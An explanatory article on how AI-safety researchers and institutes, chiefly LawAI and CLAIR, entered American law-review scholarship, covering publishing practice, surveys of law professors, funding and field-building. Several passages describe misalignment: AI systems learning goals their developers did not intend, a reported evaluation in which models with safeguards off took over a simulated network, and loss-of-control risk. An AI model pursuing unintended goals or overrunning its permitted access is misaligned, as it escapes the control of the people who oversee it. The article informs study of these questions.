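# AI-safety researchers and organizations in legal scholarship since 2023

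## How legal scholarship is published, and what AI-safety authors assumed

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. After 2023, people in the field began to write for law reviews, the scholarly journals of law schools, and their institutes began to fund legal fellowships and bring law professors together. They wanted legal scholars, and eventually courts and governments, to take up questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes a disaster, or whether the system itself could have legal duties. Their success depended partly on how American law professors publish, which differs from practice in almost every other discipline, and partly on what the newcomers asked those professors to believe about AI.

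### From draft to printed article

A law review article usually starts to circulate long before a journal prints it. The author posts a draft on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a public website for academic papers, where colleagues download it and respond. Barry Friedman, a professor at New York University, reports in *Fixing Law Reviews* (2018), a survey of the system, that most law professors do this and that many scholars no longer read the journals themselves. June Casey warns in *Article Publication Quick Guide* (2021), written for Harvard's law students, that some publications refuse work that has already appeared on such a site, but Friedman's account suggests that this deters few professors. A draft of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* went up on the philosophy archive PhilArchive in August 2024, more than a year before the Virginia Law Review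 printed the article in 2026.

Meanwhile the author takes the draft to faculty workshops, where a law school's professors question the author about it. The author quickly learns which assumptions a legal audience will not accept. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, described two workshops to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. When he presented an earlier paper on AI self-improvement, he spent most of his time trying to convince professors that AI systems of the near future might have goals and act on them. When he presented the AI rights paper at Fordham Law School, the faculty went straight to asking whether the payoffs in its game-theory table were right and how anyone would tell one AI agent from another in order to hold it to a contract. These are Salib's own recollections, and when Filan asked whether Fordham might be unusual,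 he agreed that it could be.

In an article's first footnote, authors thank everyone who commented on the draft, including workshop participants. Friedman notes that some student editors have said in surveys that this footnote influences which articles they choose. Salib and Goldstein presented their draft to both legal scholars and AI-safety researchers. They thank workshops at Fordham and Maryland law schools, the Center for AI Safety, and two Oxford institutes that studied humanity's long-term future.

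The author then uploads the manuscript to a commercial platform and sends it to dozens of law reviews at once. Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026) gives the leading platform's own figures for 2025, when 747 law reviews used it. Authors sent about a third of the year's submissions in the six weeks after 1 February and another fifth in the six weeks after 1 August. The median article was 21,656 words long. Editors sent one acceptance for every fourteen rejections. An acceptance took 19 days on average, whereas a peer-reviewed journal may take many months.

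Law students, usually in their second or third year, decide which articles to accept. Practices vary, but at Stanford the whole articles committee reads every piece before acceptance, according to the Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions*. An author who receives an offer usually "expedites", which means telling higher-ranked reviews about the offer and asking them to decide before it lapses. Stanford and several of its peers promised in 2011 to give authors at least seven days to answer any offer, as the Stanford Law Review's *For Authors* explains. At the NYU Law Review, offers that follow an expedite request stay open for only one hour, according to its *For Authors*. By expediting repeatedly, an author can get offers from successively higher-ranked reviews within a few weeks. An article's acceptance by a particular review is called its placement, and law professors treat that review's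 rank as a sign of the article's quality.

After acceptance, the students check every footnote against its source and edit the text, often in several rounds. Many reviews also run an online companion for shorter pieces. Stanford's asks for timely scholarship that a wide audience can follow, according to its *Online Essay Submissions* page.

### The argument over student editors

In most other fields, an editor sends a manuscript to specialists, often with the author's name removed, and the author may submit to only one journal at a time. Law differs on all three points, and law professors have complained for more than a century about students choosing which articles to publish.

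Their main complaint is that student editors know too little. Friedman writes that the editors are able people but have not read the literature that an article claims to advance, and that they graduate just as they start to learn the job. In a survey he cites of some two thousand professors, students and practitioners, all the groups agreed that the editors' level of legal knowledge hurts selection. The editors also have a heavy workload. If a review receives two thousand manuscripts a year and five editors screen them, each must read four hundred. Work that borrows from other disciplines is even harder to judge, and one editor told Friedman that the editor's own journal would probably publish fewer data-heavy articles because nobody had time to verify the data. AI-safety articles are also hard to judge in this way, because a law student who can check whether a footnote supports a sentence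 has no obvious way to check whether a forecast about machine learning is sound.

Salib, who once edited a law review, is "weakly in favor" of the system. He told Filan that peer review has its own problems, drawing partly on the experience of his co-author Goldstein, a philosopher. The few available reviewers in a specialty, he said, push authors toward the narrow questions that interest them, and unfashionable ideas go to reviewers who already disbelieve them. At a law review, several dozen clever generalists argue about the same paper. A law professor defending student editing on the TeachPrivacy blog adds that peer review is slower, because an author rejected by one journal must start again at the next one down the list.

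Friedman offers what he calls a "perverse defense" of the system he wants to reform. There are so many law reviews, he writes, that one of them will usually take a chance on a piece that its peers find "off the wall". Stronger articles then move up to more prestigious reviews as writers seek better offers, and expert readers sort good work from bad after publication. He doubts that the system works this well, and thinks the burdens on students and faculty are unacceptable even if it does. He also concedes that the system is more likely to err by publishing articles that experts would find dubious but that intrigue less knowledgeable editors. Because this openness admits bad ideas as well as neglected good ones, a newcomer's success in placing a strange thesis is, by itself, weak evidence that the argument holds.

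Unfashionable ideas are probably easier to publish in law than elsewhere, but publication doesn't ensure that anyone notices them. Friedman cites one study in which 43 percent of law review articles were never cited, and another in which an article in a top-ten journal was seven times as likely to attract a citation as one in the journal ranked eighty-fifth. An outsider therefore needs a high placement, and editors' shortcuts matter more at the top journals. Fagan's *The Coming Law Review Shortage* describes students who screen thousands of manuscripts by the author's prestige and the topic's trendiness. An AI article by a professor at a middling law school would be hurt by the author's affiliation but, in the last few years, helped by its topic.

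In *Political Ideology and the Law Review Selection Process*, Chilton, Masur and Rozema (2020) compared the politics of editors at 15 top law reviews between 1990 and 2005 with the politics of the authors they published. Boards with more conservatives accepted more articles by conservatives. The evidence suggested that this was not favouritism and that editors were better at judging work by people who shared their views. If the same holds for technical subjects, an AI-safety paper would do best where an editor already follows AI research, though this is a guess based on a study of politics. Salib had expected it to be random which law review accepted his paper, if any did, and was surprised when Virginia took it.

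Legal scholarship may become harder to publish. Fagan roughly estimates that authors used to write about 5,000 articles a year for some 5,600 publication slots, and that AI writing tools will raise the number of articles to about 8,000. He expects editors to respond by relying more on the author's reputation.

### From law reviews to courts and agencies

Salib told Filan, "To a first approximation, no one reads law review articles." He compares them to reference books, which people consult for one argument or one chapter. Courts use them this way and cite them fairly regularly, often for a point in a subsection. According to research Friedman cites, the US Supreme Court's citations to law reviews peaked around the 1970s and 1980s. In another study's sample of 198 articles, judges cited fewer than half, but when they did cite an article, they engaged with its argument more often than other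 scholars did.

Salib puts more weight on a slower route, in which ideas spread among judges, officials and the people who staff new administrations. His first example is antitrust, the law of monopolies and competition. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars argued in law reviews that antitrust should focus on consumer welfare, above all on prices, and they helped turn the field in that direction. His second example is the reversal of that shift. Lina Khan argued in a student note in the Yale Law Journal that corporate size alone can be harmful, the idea caught on among progressives, and President Biden later appointed her to chair the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. His third example is the Model Penal Code, a criminal code drafted by legal experts who had no power to enact it. Salib says some states adopted parts of it mainly because it was available when they wanted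 to replace their own confusing law.

He hopes for something similar with AI. He expects that everyone will eventually decide something must be done, and that officials will then choose among the packages of ideas already available. His examples show that this can happen, but he picked them because they succeeded, and thousands of articles appear every year. The antitrust scholars also needed at least a decade. Salib says the sceptics he meets among AI-safety researchers mostly expect superintelligence soon and doubt that legal reform can accomplish anything in the time left.

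### Three premises about AI

A law professor had to accept three assumptions about AI, at least for the sake of argument, to find the newcomers' proposals worth discussing. Few professors had done so before. Many legal scholars of AI wrote about bias or privacy, and Salib found them largely uninterested in existential risk.

One premise concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable tasks. Salib and Goldstein add that such systems would pursue high-level goals on their own by making long-term plans and carrying them out in the real world. That would make them AI agents, which are systems that plan and act toward a goal with little human direction.

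This premise is much easier to accept in December 2026 than it was in 2023. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A computer can check every step of the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models extra access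 at the start.

The next premise is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not want. Filan and Salib discuss two ways it could arise. First, developers train a system by rewarding results that look right, so they may reward the wrong thing when results are hard to check. Filan's example is a vaccine that works in the short run but kills the patient five years later. Second, even if developers reward exactly what they want, the system may learn a slightly different goal that matches theirs in training but differs elsewhere. Salib assumes only that what an AI system wants would not completely overlap with what humans want, not that it would be the opposite.

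Versions of Salib's article with Goldstein differ in how strongly they claim that AGI will be misaligned. In one abstract, Salib and Goldstein write that leading researchers agree that some AGI systems "will likely be" misaligned. In a draft posted on SSRN, they write that such systems will be misaligned "by default". A cautious reader could accept the first claim, which requires only that some of many systems fail, and reject the second, which predicts how the technology normally turns out.

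The last premise is that the result could be catastrophic. A catastrophic risk is one of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Existential risks are the subset that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Salib and Goldstein reason by analogy with nations, whose incompatible goals can lead them to fight. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they also cite warnings by the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of a loss of control that ends in human extinction, or something about as bad, at 19 percent. That figure reflects researchers' beliefs and can't be tested against a history of similar events. An AI agent can also cause serious harm without being misaligned, by obeying a user who orders it to break the law.

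All three premises leave open whether an AI system is conscious. For these authors' purposes, a system has a goal if it keeps steering events toward some outcome, which it can do without feeling anything. Salib and Goldstein set aside the separate debate over whether AI systems could suffer and whether people would then owe them protection. They argue that human safety, rather than AI welfare, is the right basis for thinking about AI rights.

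### Why an AI system has neither rights nor duties

The law's categories do not depend on consciousness. A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A corporation, the standard example, has no body or feelings, but it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Salib asked Filan to imagine Apple without this status. It could not enforce a large contract if the other side broke it, or go to court if the people who knew its bank passwords emptied its accounts.

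The law today treats an AI system as the property of a company or a person. Salib says that if the owner took the digital coins from a wallet the system had been using, the owner would therefore only be taking its own property. An AI agent also cannot sue someone who breaks a bargain with it.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, Cullen O'Keefe explains that AI agents currently have no legal duties because the law imposes duties on persons, and AI systems are not persons. An employer must often pay for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, that an employee commits at work. Courts cannot simply extend that rule to the owner of an AI agent, because the agent has no duty to breach and so cannot commit a tort. O'Keefe describes legal personhood as a bundle of duties and rights, and argues that the law could give AI agents the duties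 without the rights.

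## The Institute for Law and AI: from longtermism to a legal research institute

O'Keefe is director of research at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a non-profit with staff in Washington and in Cambridge, England. LawAI calls itself a think tank on the legal problems of AI. It started in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, which had the much broader aim of using law on behalf of future generations. The project grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

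### A student group and its research agenda

The idea for the project came up in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, according to Jonas Schuett's launch announcement, *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (2020). By August 2020 the founders had registered a charity, hosted a seminar at the law school and run a first summer fellowship. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had funded them twice on the advice of Effective Giving, which advises philanthropists.

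LawAI now describes its founding differently. According to its introductory page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and launched the project to find the most impactful areas for legal research. The page doesn't mention the student group or effective altruism.

The founders called their field "legal priorities research", a term Winter explained in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). He said legal scholars should compare possible research questions and state openly why they choose one over another. He wanted them to look for the world's biggest problems, rather than the biggest problems within law, and then ask what law could do about them.

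Longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority, largely determined which problems the project worked on. In 2020 the project chose advanced AI as one of four areas, alongside synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Its research agenda, *Legal priorities research* (Winter et al., January 2021), kept AI, synthetic biology and institutional design, added research on research itself, and named space governance and animal law as candidates for later.

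Winter saw two ways for law to help future people. One was to give them general protection, for instance in constitutions. He said that 81 constitutions already protected future generations, but often with little effect. Nigeria and South Sudan had written special funds into their constitutions and never set them up. He thought clauses that extended environmental rights, as in Germany and Brazil, gave the strongest protection in practice. Constitutions also last only 16 years on average, so they may not survive long enough to protect people living a century from now.

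The other way was to use law against particular dangers. Winter's example was endangerment law, which can punish an arsonist for risking lives even if the burning house is empty. He suggested that the same reasoning might already apply to a company that develops very powerful AI without making sure it is safe. He also wondered whether courts would be a better place than legislatures to press such claims, since future people cannot vote, but he told the podcast he was not sure.

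### The survey of law professors

In 2021 Martínez and Winter circulated a working paper on a survey of 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. They wanted to know whether the profession already accepted the basic claims of "legal longtermism", that law can and should protect the far future.

Martínez and Winter's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022) summarizes the survey's results and includes its questions. Each professor rated from 0 to 100 how much the country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive today, people at several distances in the future, animals, the environment and AI. The gap between the two ratings was largest for people living more than 100 years from now. The professors wanted these people to have more than three times the protection they thought the law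 currently gives them, which is roughly the level they thought people alive today already have.

Martínez and Winter also asked about standing, the right to bring a case before a court. According to a summary republished by the Environmental Law Institute, 99 percent of professors saw a reasonable basis in existing law for granting standing to people inside the jurisdiction, and 90 percent did for people outside it. The shares were 74 percent for the environment, 68 percent for people living up to 100 years from now, 59 percent for animals and 51 percent for people living more than 100 years from now.

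*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what AI researchers and the public believe, reviews this survey together with a later one by Martínez and Tobia (2023). The professors wanted less protection for sentient AI than for any other group, and strongly disagreed that AI systems are legal persons. The public was also reluctant. Martínez and Winter (2021) put similar questions to 1,061 American adults in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, and only about a third would grant a sentient AI personhood or standing in at least some cases.

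The professors also said whether they agreed that law offers "feasible, predictable" ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now and at least 1,000 years from now. They answered for law as a whole and for eight areas of it.

| | Agreed, 100+ years | Agreed, 1,000+ years |
|---|---|---|
| Law as a whole | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
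| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

The professors also answered for particular issues over the 100-year horizon. Climate change came first, with 84 percent seeing feasible legal ways to influence the long-term future, followed by animal welfare (78 percent), space governance and global poverty (74 percent each), nuclear war (66 percent) and synthetic biology (65 percent). AI came last at 56 percent. Winter told Hear This Idea that this made some sense, because people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to make advanced AI do what its developers intend. The professors answered before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the AI figure may well be out of date.

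Four areas of law scored higher in the table than law as a whole, with environmental law ahead by more than eleven points. This is inconsistent, because environmental law is part of law, so anyone who thinks that environmental law can shape the next century should think that law can. Winter called this one of the funniest results. He and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific claim to be more likely than the general claim it implies. Asking about environmental law instead of law in general raised the score by about as much as the gap between environmental and tort law.

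It is hard to judge how well the survey's results represent law professors in general. Participation was voluntary, and Martínez and Winter do not report the number of professors invited or the response rate in their 2022 summary. People who care about future generations are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. The researchers also advocated the view they were testing. In its *Annual Report 2022*, the Legal Priorities Project classed its law professor surveys as "field-building inspired research", meaning it had chosen them partly to attract scholars to its cause.

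The survey still shows that several hundred legal academics were willing to endorse strong protection for the far future, which many people would not have guessed. Comparisons between issues are more reliable than the absolute percentages, since the same people answered each question. The 28-point gap between climate change and AI is especially believable because the project's researchers, who had put AI on their own short list, had no reason to want it. The American adults, whose answers do not depend on which professors replied, also wanted far more protection for future people than they thought the law provides.

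The rating questions have a different weakness, which a perfect sample would not fix. Respondents could raise every group's score because the questions did not require anyone to give up anything to protect future people. Real laws involve trade-offs, and a professor who gives the far future a high score might still oppose a tax or a ban that would help it.

In the *Annual Report 2022*, the project noted that several general American law reviews had accepted the survey article while others were still considering it, as is usual when authors expedite. The acceptances are weak evidence of the survey's quality, since the student editors may not have had time to verify the data.

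### The debate on Verfassungsblog

In June 2022 the project held a forum on longtermism and the law with the University of Hamburg. Amal Sethi, the co-host at Hamburg, had taken part in the project's 2021 summer fellowship. Sixty-seven researchers applied and about 30 attended. According to the programme of the *2022 Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law*, speakers on the first morning presented the law professor survey and a study of constitutions, then discussed competition law for AI companies, the market for AI hardware, and the history of decisions not to build a technology.

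Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law, published a selection of the contributions as a debate that August. The project counted five of the posts among its own output for the year. Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a rule for deciding doubtful cases in favour of humanity's long-term interests. Others wrote about constitutional rights for future generations, links with animal law, and what earlier cases of technological restraint could teach people worried about AI.

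In their post, Martínez and Winter called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate" because liberals and conservatives, men and women, and professors with different legal training had all answered the surveys in much the same way. They thought longtermists could therefore spend less effort on persuading people of the principle and more on turning it into policy. But the surveys supported only the principle, and Martínez and Winter had themselves limited the finding earlier in the post to agreement "on an abstract level". Respondents didn't have to choose one programme over its rivals, as voters do when they give a mandate.

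A reader commenting on the post as Pyrrhon von Elis raised two objections. The first was that nobody can foresee a law's long-term effects, so legislators cannot define what would violate a duty to the future and end up writing mission statements that courts can hardly apply. The second was that moral views change. Laws on homosexuality and drugs have had to catch up with public opinion, and people a century from now may not want what today's lawmakers try to secure for them.

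The first objection is the stronger one. It applies to the constitutions that promised funds nobody created, but less to a law against a specific danger, such as a rule that a company must test an AI system before release. The second matters less for existential risk, since few changes in moral values would lead people to approve of letting humanity die out. Both objections therefore favour narrow laws against particular disasters over general rights for the future. The project soon moved in that direction, though its stated reasons were different.

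### FTX and the turn to AI

The project depended on a few donors close to effective altruism. The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given it nearly $1.2 million by July 2022, according to the entry *Institute for Law and AI* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The entry also lists more than $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future Fund gave about three quarters of the money listed there, which does not include Delo's gifts.

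FTX went bankrupt four months later. The Legal Priorities Project did not disclose in the public version of its *Annual Report 2022*, published in May 2023, how much of the Future Fund's money had arrived or whether it had to return any. It offered major donors and close collaborators a separate version with confidential updates. The project did not shrink at once. It had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff during 2022 and 6.7 on 1 January 2023. It spent about $1.1 million in 2022 and raised about $1.3 million, and it wanted at least another $1.1 million to keep going for a year.

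In the same report, the project announced that it would concentrate on AI, partly because recent breakthroughs had led it to expect transformative AI much sooner. It also said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made law professors and officials take AI seriously, and that AI researchers increasingly agreed on useful measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling access to computing hardware. It added that lawyers could help put such measures into practice.

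Two other reasons concerned longtermism itself. The project reported that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work "since the FTX crisis". It also believed it had already succeeded in presenting legal protection for future generations as common sense, and that further research would bring diminishing returns. These two claims are in tension. In February 2023, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) still described the principles of legal longtermism as widely endorsed. The most likely explanation is that professors had agreed with the idea in a questionnaire but disliked the movement associated with it, especially after its most famous donor turned out to be running a fraud.

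The scandal cannot fully explain the change, because the shift toward AI began in 2022, before FTX failed. Early that year the project advertised four positions for senior researchers and received 79 applications, but it hired only Matthijs Maas, as a senior research fellow in law and AI. It blamed the shortage of senior legal scholars who already knew longtermism or existential risk. An organization looking for AI lawyers would have many more candidates.

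Under the new plan, the project would study American law more, because it expected an American company to build the most powerful AI. It would write more reports for officials and fewer academic papers, since journals are slow and it now thought time was short. It planned no new major research on general protection for future generations.

The organization changed its name about a year after FTX's collapse. It was still posting under its old web address in late November 2023, and by 7 February 2024 it was advertising a fellowship as LawAI, according to the dated list of posts in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. LawAI's website now gives only the substantive reasons for the change: the organization became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and it saw a lack of rigorous legal research on AI. The account from 2023 is more informative because it also admits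 that longtermism had become harder to promote.

The mission statements changed accordingly. In 2020 the project's mission was legal research "that tackles the world's most pressing problems", which it said meant focusing on protecting future generations. By the 2022 report the aim was research "that mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". In LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the aim is legal analysis in the service of "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". This version no longer mentions pressing problems, existential risk or future generations, but it keeps the word "independent", which has been in the mission statement from the start.

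The time horizon has shortened too. Martínez and Winter had asked professors about the next thousand years. In his message for 2025, Winter writes that today's legal decisions will plausibly shape humanity's path "for decades to come". A lawyer can accept that without any particular view on the moral weight of distant generations. Yet the people in charge are largely the same. Winter is still the director, O'Keefe sat on the project's board before he joined the staff, and Martínez remains a director. The documents don't show whether they hold the same views as before and have found a vocabulary that more lawyers share, or have come to think that the risks are near enough to make longtermism unnecessary.

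Much of LawAI's current work is conventional legal policy work. In 2025 Winter advised the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, while it drafted the safety chapter of a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models. In Washington, LawAI's staff briefed congressional aides on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and argued that it had problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may put into a budget bill. A third team develops more speculative ideas, including AI agents designed to obey the law.

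### Fellowships, the Summer Institute and the Cambridge Forum

LawAI spends much of its effort recruiting other people, which it calls field-building. Its main programme is a paid summer research fellowship for graduate law students, practising professionals and academics. Each fellow joins one of three tracks that match the institute's teams: US law and policy, EU law, or Legal Frontiers, which does speculative work. They work on a research project with a mentor from the institute, get help with career planning, and spend one week with the other fellows in Washington or Cambridge. Speakers in 2025 included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The 2026 fellowship was to last ten weeks.

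The fellowship used to be much narrower. For 2023, the project wanted five to ten fellows who were "already familiar with longtermism" and would work mostly on questions set by its staff and partners. LawAI's current description of the fellowship doesn't mention longtermism.

LawAI reports receiving 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Part of the increase came from a new winter fellowship, but the summer programme alone drew 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the previous year's total. Many people evidently want to work on AI law, or at least want a paid position in it, but the figures do not measure how many legal scholars accept LawAI's view of the risks. LawAI calls the fellowship highly selective but does not say how many people it admitted.

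Fellows on the EU track have worked on a legal commentary on the AI Act that LawAI publishes with the University of Cambridge. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow, has published an article on how new transparency rules for AI conflict with trade secrets. Henry Thompson, an economist, used his fellowship to study misaligned AI agents. In his simple model, such an agent behaves normally if it has a limited budget and faces government sanctions, so good institutions can partly replace technical work on the agent's goals.

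Thompson is now an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi. LawAI's report features him and two other former fellows, Alexandra Jumper and Madalina Nicolai, who both work at LawAI. One former summer fellow was due to join the European AI Office in 2026. Two of LawAI's former research scholars had started there in 2025, and two more had accepted offers. Others have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies and think tanks. The fellowship may have helped some of them get these jobs, but it also selects people who would do well anyway. Before joining LawAI, Jumper edited the Harvard Law Review, clerked for two federal judges and worked as a lawyer at the State Department.

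The Summer Institute is a shorter event for people newer to the subject. At the first one, in Oxford in 2022, 35 law students and graduates spent a week learning about longtermist legal research. The organizers wanted to reach people outside the longtermist movement, and 402 of the 473 applicants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. Only 14 of those 402 attended, compared with 21 of the other 71, so applicants already familiar with longtermism were more than eight times as likely to attend. Familiar applicants may have been stronger in other ways, which could explain the difference.

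Four months later, one participant reported turning down a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI. The organizers had asked participants to report good outcomes, so these answers don't cover the people who went back to their old plans.

The 2025 Summer Institute lasted five days in Airlie, Virginia. Participants discussed liability, insurance and export controls, and heard from speakers including Yoshua Bengio. The Cambridge Forum on Law and AI is a similar four-day event on European law, where participants can present unfinished papers in short talks. Together, these two events and a workshop on law-following AI drew more than 200 participants in 2025.

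Prize money also brought in established scholars. In 2022 the project offered prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for papers on how governments' cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic and existential risks. A panel that included professors from Harvard and Illinois judged anonymous entries, without review by the project's staff. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both well-known law professors, shared second prize. First prize went to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, whose paper grew out of his fellowship at the project a year earlier. The competition got good lawyers to write about a question that longtermists had chosen, without requiring them to become longtermists.

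### Donors and independence

LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and expected to grow by another 50 percent during 2026. It spent $5.1 million in 2025, more than four times what the project had spent in 2022. About 71 percent of the 2025 spending went on staff. An institute of this size can influence which questions young legal scholars study, so it matters who funds it.

One worry is that donors who fear an AI catastrophe are paying to create a literature about it, which they could do without dictating any conclusions. If they fund fellowships on catastrophic risk and nobody funds comparable ones on other topics, such as AI in welfare offices, more young lawyers will write about catastrophe and fewer about welfare. Scholars who depend on the same few donors may also hesitate to argue that the risk is exaggerated. In its 2022 report, the project wrote that it had depended mainly on large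 effective altruist grantmakers and wanted to avoid "relying on a handful of or even a single major donor".

LawAI says it is independent. It reports support from "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" and says that donations help it stay free of commercial and political influence. It also says it has no party affiliation and works with people across political lines. But its annual report for 2025 does not name the donors or give the size of their gifts, so readers cannot check how diverse they are. Its assurances about commercial and political influence also do not address influence from the philanthropists who fund it.

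The founders can reasonably answer that they had made AI one of their priorities by 2020, before the Future Fund existed, and it seems likely that the donors chose them because they already agreed. If so, the donors did not change Winter and Martínez's views. But they did decide that this group, rather than one with other priorities, would have the money to hire 28 people. That decision may matter more to the balance of legal scholarship than whether anyone at LawAI ever took instructions from donors.

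LawAI seems less exposed to commercial influence than it was. In 2022, two of the project's five directors, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe has since left the company for LawAI, and Leung is no longer on the board. LawAI still advises companies as well as governments and universities, and its annual report does not make clear whether the companies pay.

The institute also has affiliates who are not its employees. Its 2025 team list includes Salib as a visiting senior fellow and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on liability for AI disasters, as a non-resident senior fellow. It also lists professors at Fordham, Alabama and several other law schools as research affiliates. Citations and praise among these scholars are weaker evidence of acceptance by the legal academy than citations and praise from professors with no connection to LawAI.

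## The Center for Law and AI Risk and its network of law professors

LawAI hires researchers and pays fellows, and some of them later move to universities or governments. The Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR) began with people who already had law school posts. Their universities paid them, and they could teach students, present drafts to other faculties and submit articles under a professor's name. But they lacked colleagues who shared their interest. Salib, who runs CLAIR with two other professors, told Filan that he needed little help with writing, since most law review articles have a single author, but that having people to try ideas on was very useful.

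Scholars who want a university career also have to do work that universities reward. When Salib looked for his first job, he said, nobody could apply as a scholar of law and AI; a candidate had to be, say, a specialist in civil procedure who also had a paper on machine learning. His own early work was about using machine learning to run existing law better, for instance by simulating juries so that more class actions could go ahead. He had the idea for the AI rights article at about that time but put it aside, and colleagues he spoke to about existential risk asked whether it was science fiction. Unlike researchers employed by LawAI, he had tenure to consider, and he committed himself fully to the subject only after he had mostly finished a "pretty normal-looking tenure package", the publications a university uses to decide whether to make a professor's job permanent.

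### The summit and its research agenda

Salib became convinced of the danger from AI after reading the book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He began advising the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and helped it organize a summit for law professors interested in existential risk from AI. According to *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), the summit took place in August 2023 and included more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI-safety specialists. Through the summit Salib met Yonathan Arbel, a scholar of private law at the University of Alabama, and Kevin Frazier, then at St. Thomas University, who now run CLAIR with him.

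Eight law professors published the agenda from the summit in March 2024 in the online magazine Lawfare. They reported that the participants expected AI to affect all of society, though they disagreed about how much and how soon, and that they saw a danger of large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom". The professors argued that the subject was less foreign to lawyers than it looked, because making an AI system do what its developers want is another case of the principal-agent problem, which arises whenever one party acts for another and may have different aims or better information. Lawyers have long written rules for company managers and other agents of this kind.

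The agenda contains 64 questions, most of them grouped by field of law. For example, if the government shut down a dangerous AI model in an emergency, would it have to compensate the owner for taking its property? Would AI companies break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development? The list was meant to let professors of property or antitrust start on such questions without learning machine learning. It also reflected work the group already had under way. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, one of the eight, posted a draft of *Governing AI Agents* (2024), on the principal-agent problem, only five weeks later.

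The professors described their subject differently to different audiences. In the agenda they wrote of "societal-scale risks" and never used the word "existential". When Arbel recommended the same document on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, he said it focused on "existential and systemic AI risks". The eight authors may have needed wording that all of them could sign, and Salib speaks openly about existential risk, so the difference was not necessarily concealment. Still, a law professor could like the agenda without accepting the premise that brought Salib to the subject.

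Another of the eight, Chinmayi Sharma, teaches at Fordham, where Salib's AI rights paper got the friendly reception he described to Filan. That reception is therefore weaker evidence of a general change among law faculties than one at a school with no link to the network would be.

In the agenda, Arbel and colleagues called CLAIR "newly formed" and promised it would let scholars discuss unfinished papers and meet others in the field. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power to legal scholars who needed it.

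### The symposium that did not happen

A few months earlier, Salib, Arbel and Frazier had tried to arrange something more ambitious, a symposium on AI safety at a top law review. For a symposium, a law review's editors choose a theme, gather several papers on it and bring the writers together. The professors' proposal appeared on Manifund, a funding platform that gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget to award to projects they favour.

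According to the proposal, a symposium at a top law review would "lend a lot of credibility and prestige to AI safety in legal academia" and make later field-building easier. The grant was for participants' flights and hotels, and already having the money was supposed to make a review more likely to agree. The proposal listed a lack of interest from top reviews as the main way the plan could fail. In that case, the professors could spend the grant on something else, such as a prize competition, provided that it reduced existential risk by making AI safety more prominent in law.

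Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, recommended the grant as a regrantor. He thought interest in AI was surging among legal academics and that this was the best time to approach the reviews, but he warned that acceptance was not guaranteed. He declared no conflict of interest, although Salib had been advising his center when it held the summit. Hendrycks may not have considered this a conflict because the grant would have covered travel rather than Salib's own work.

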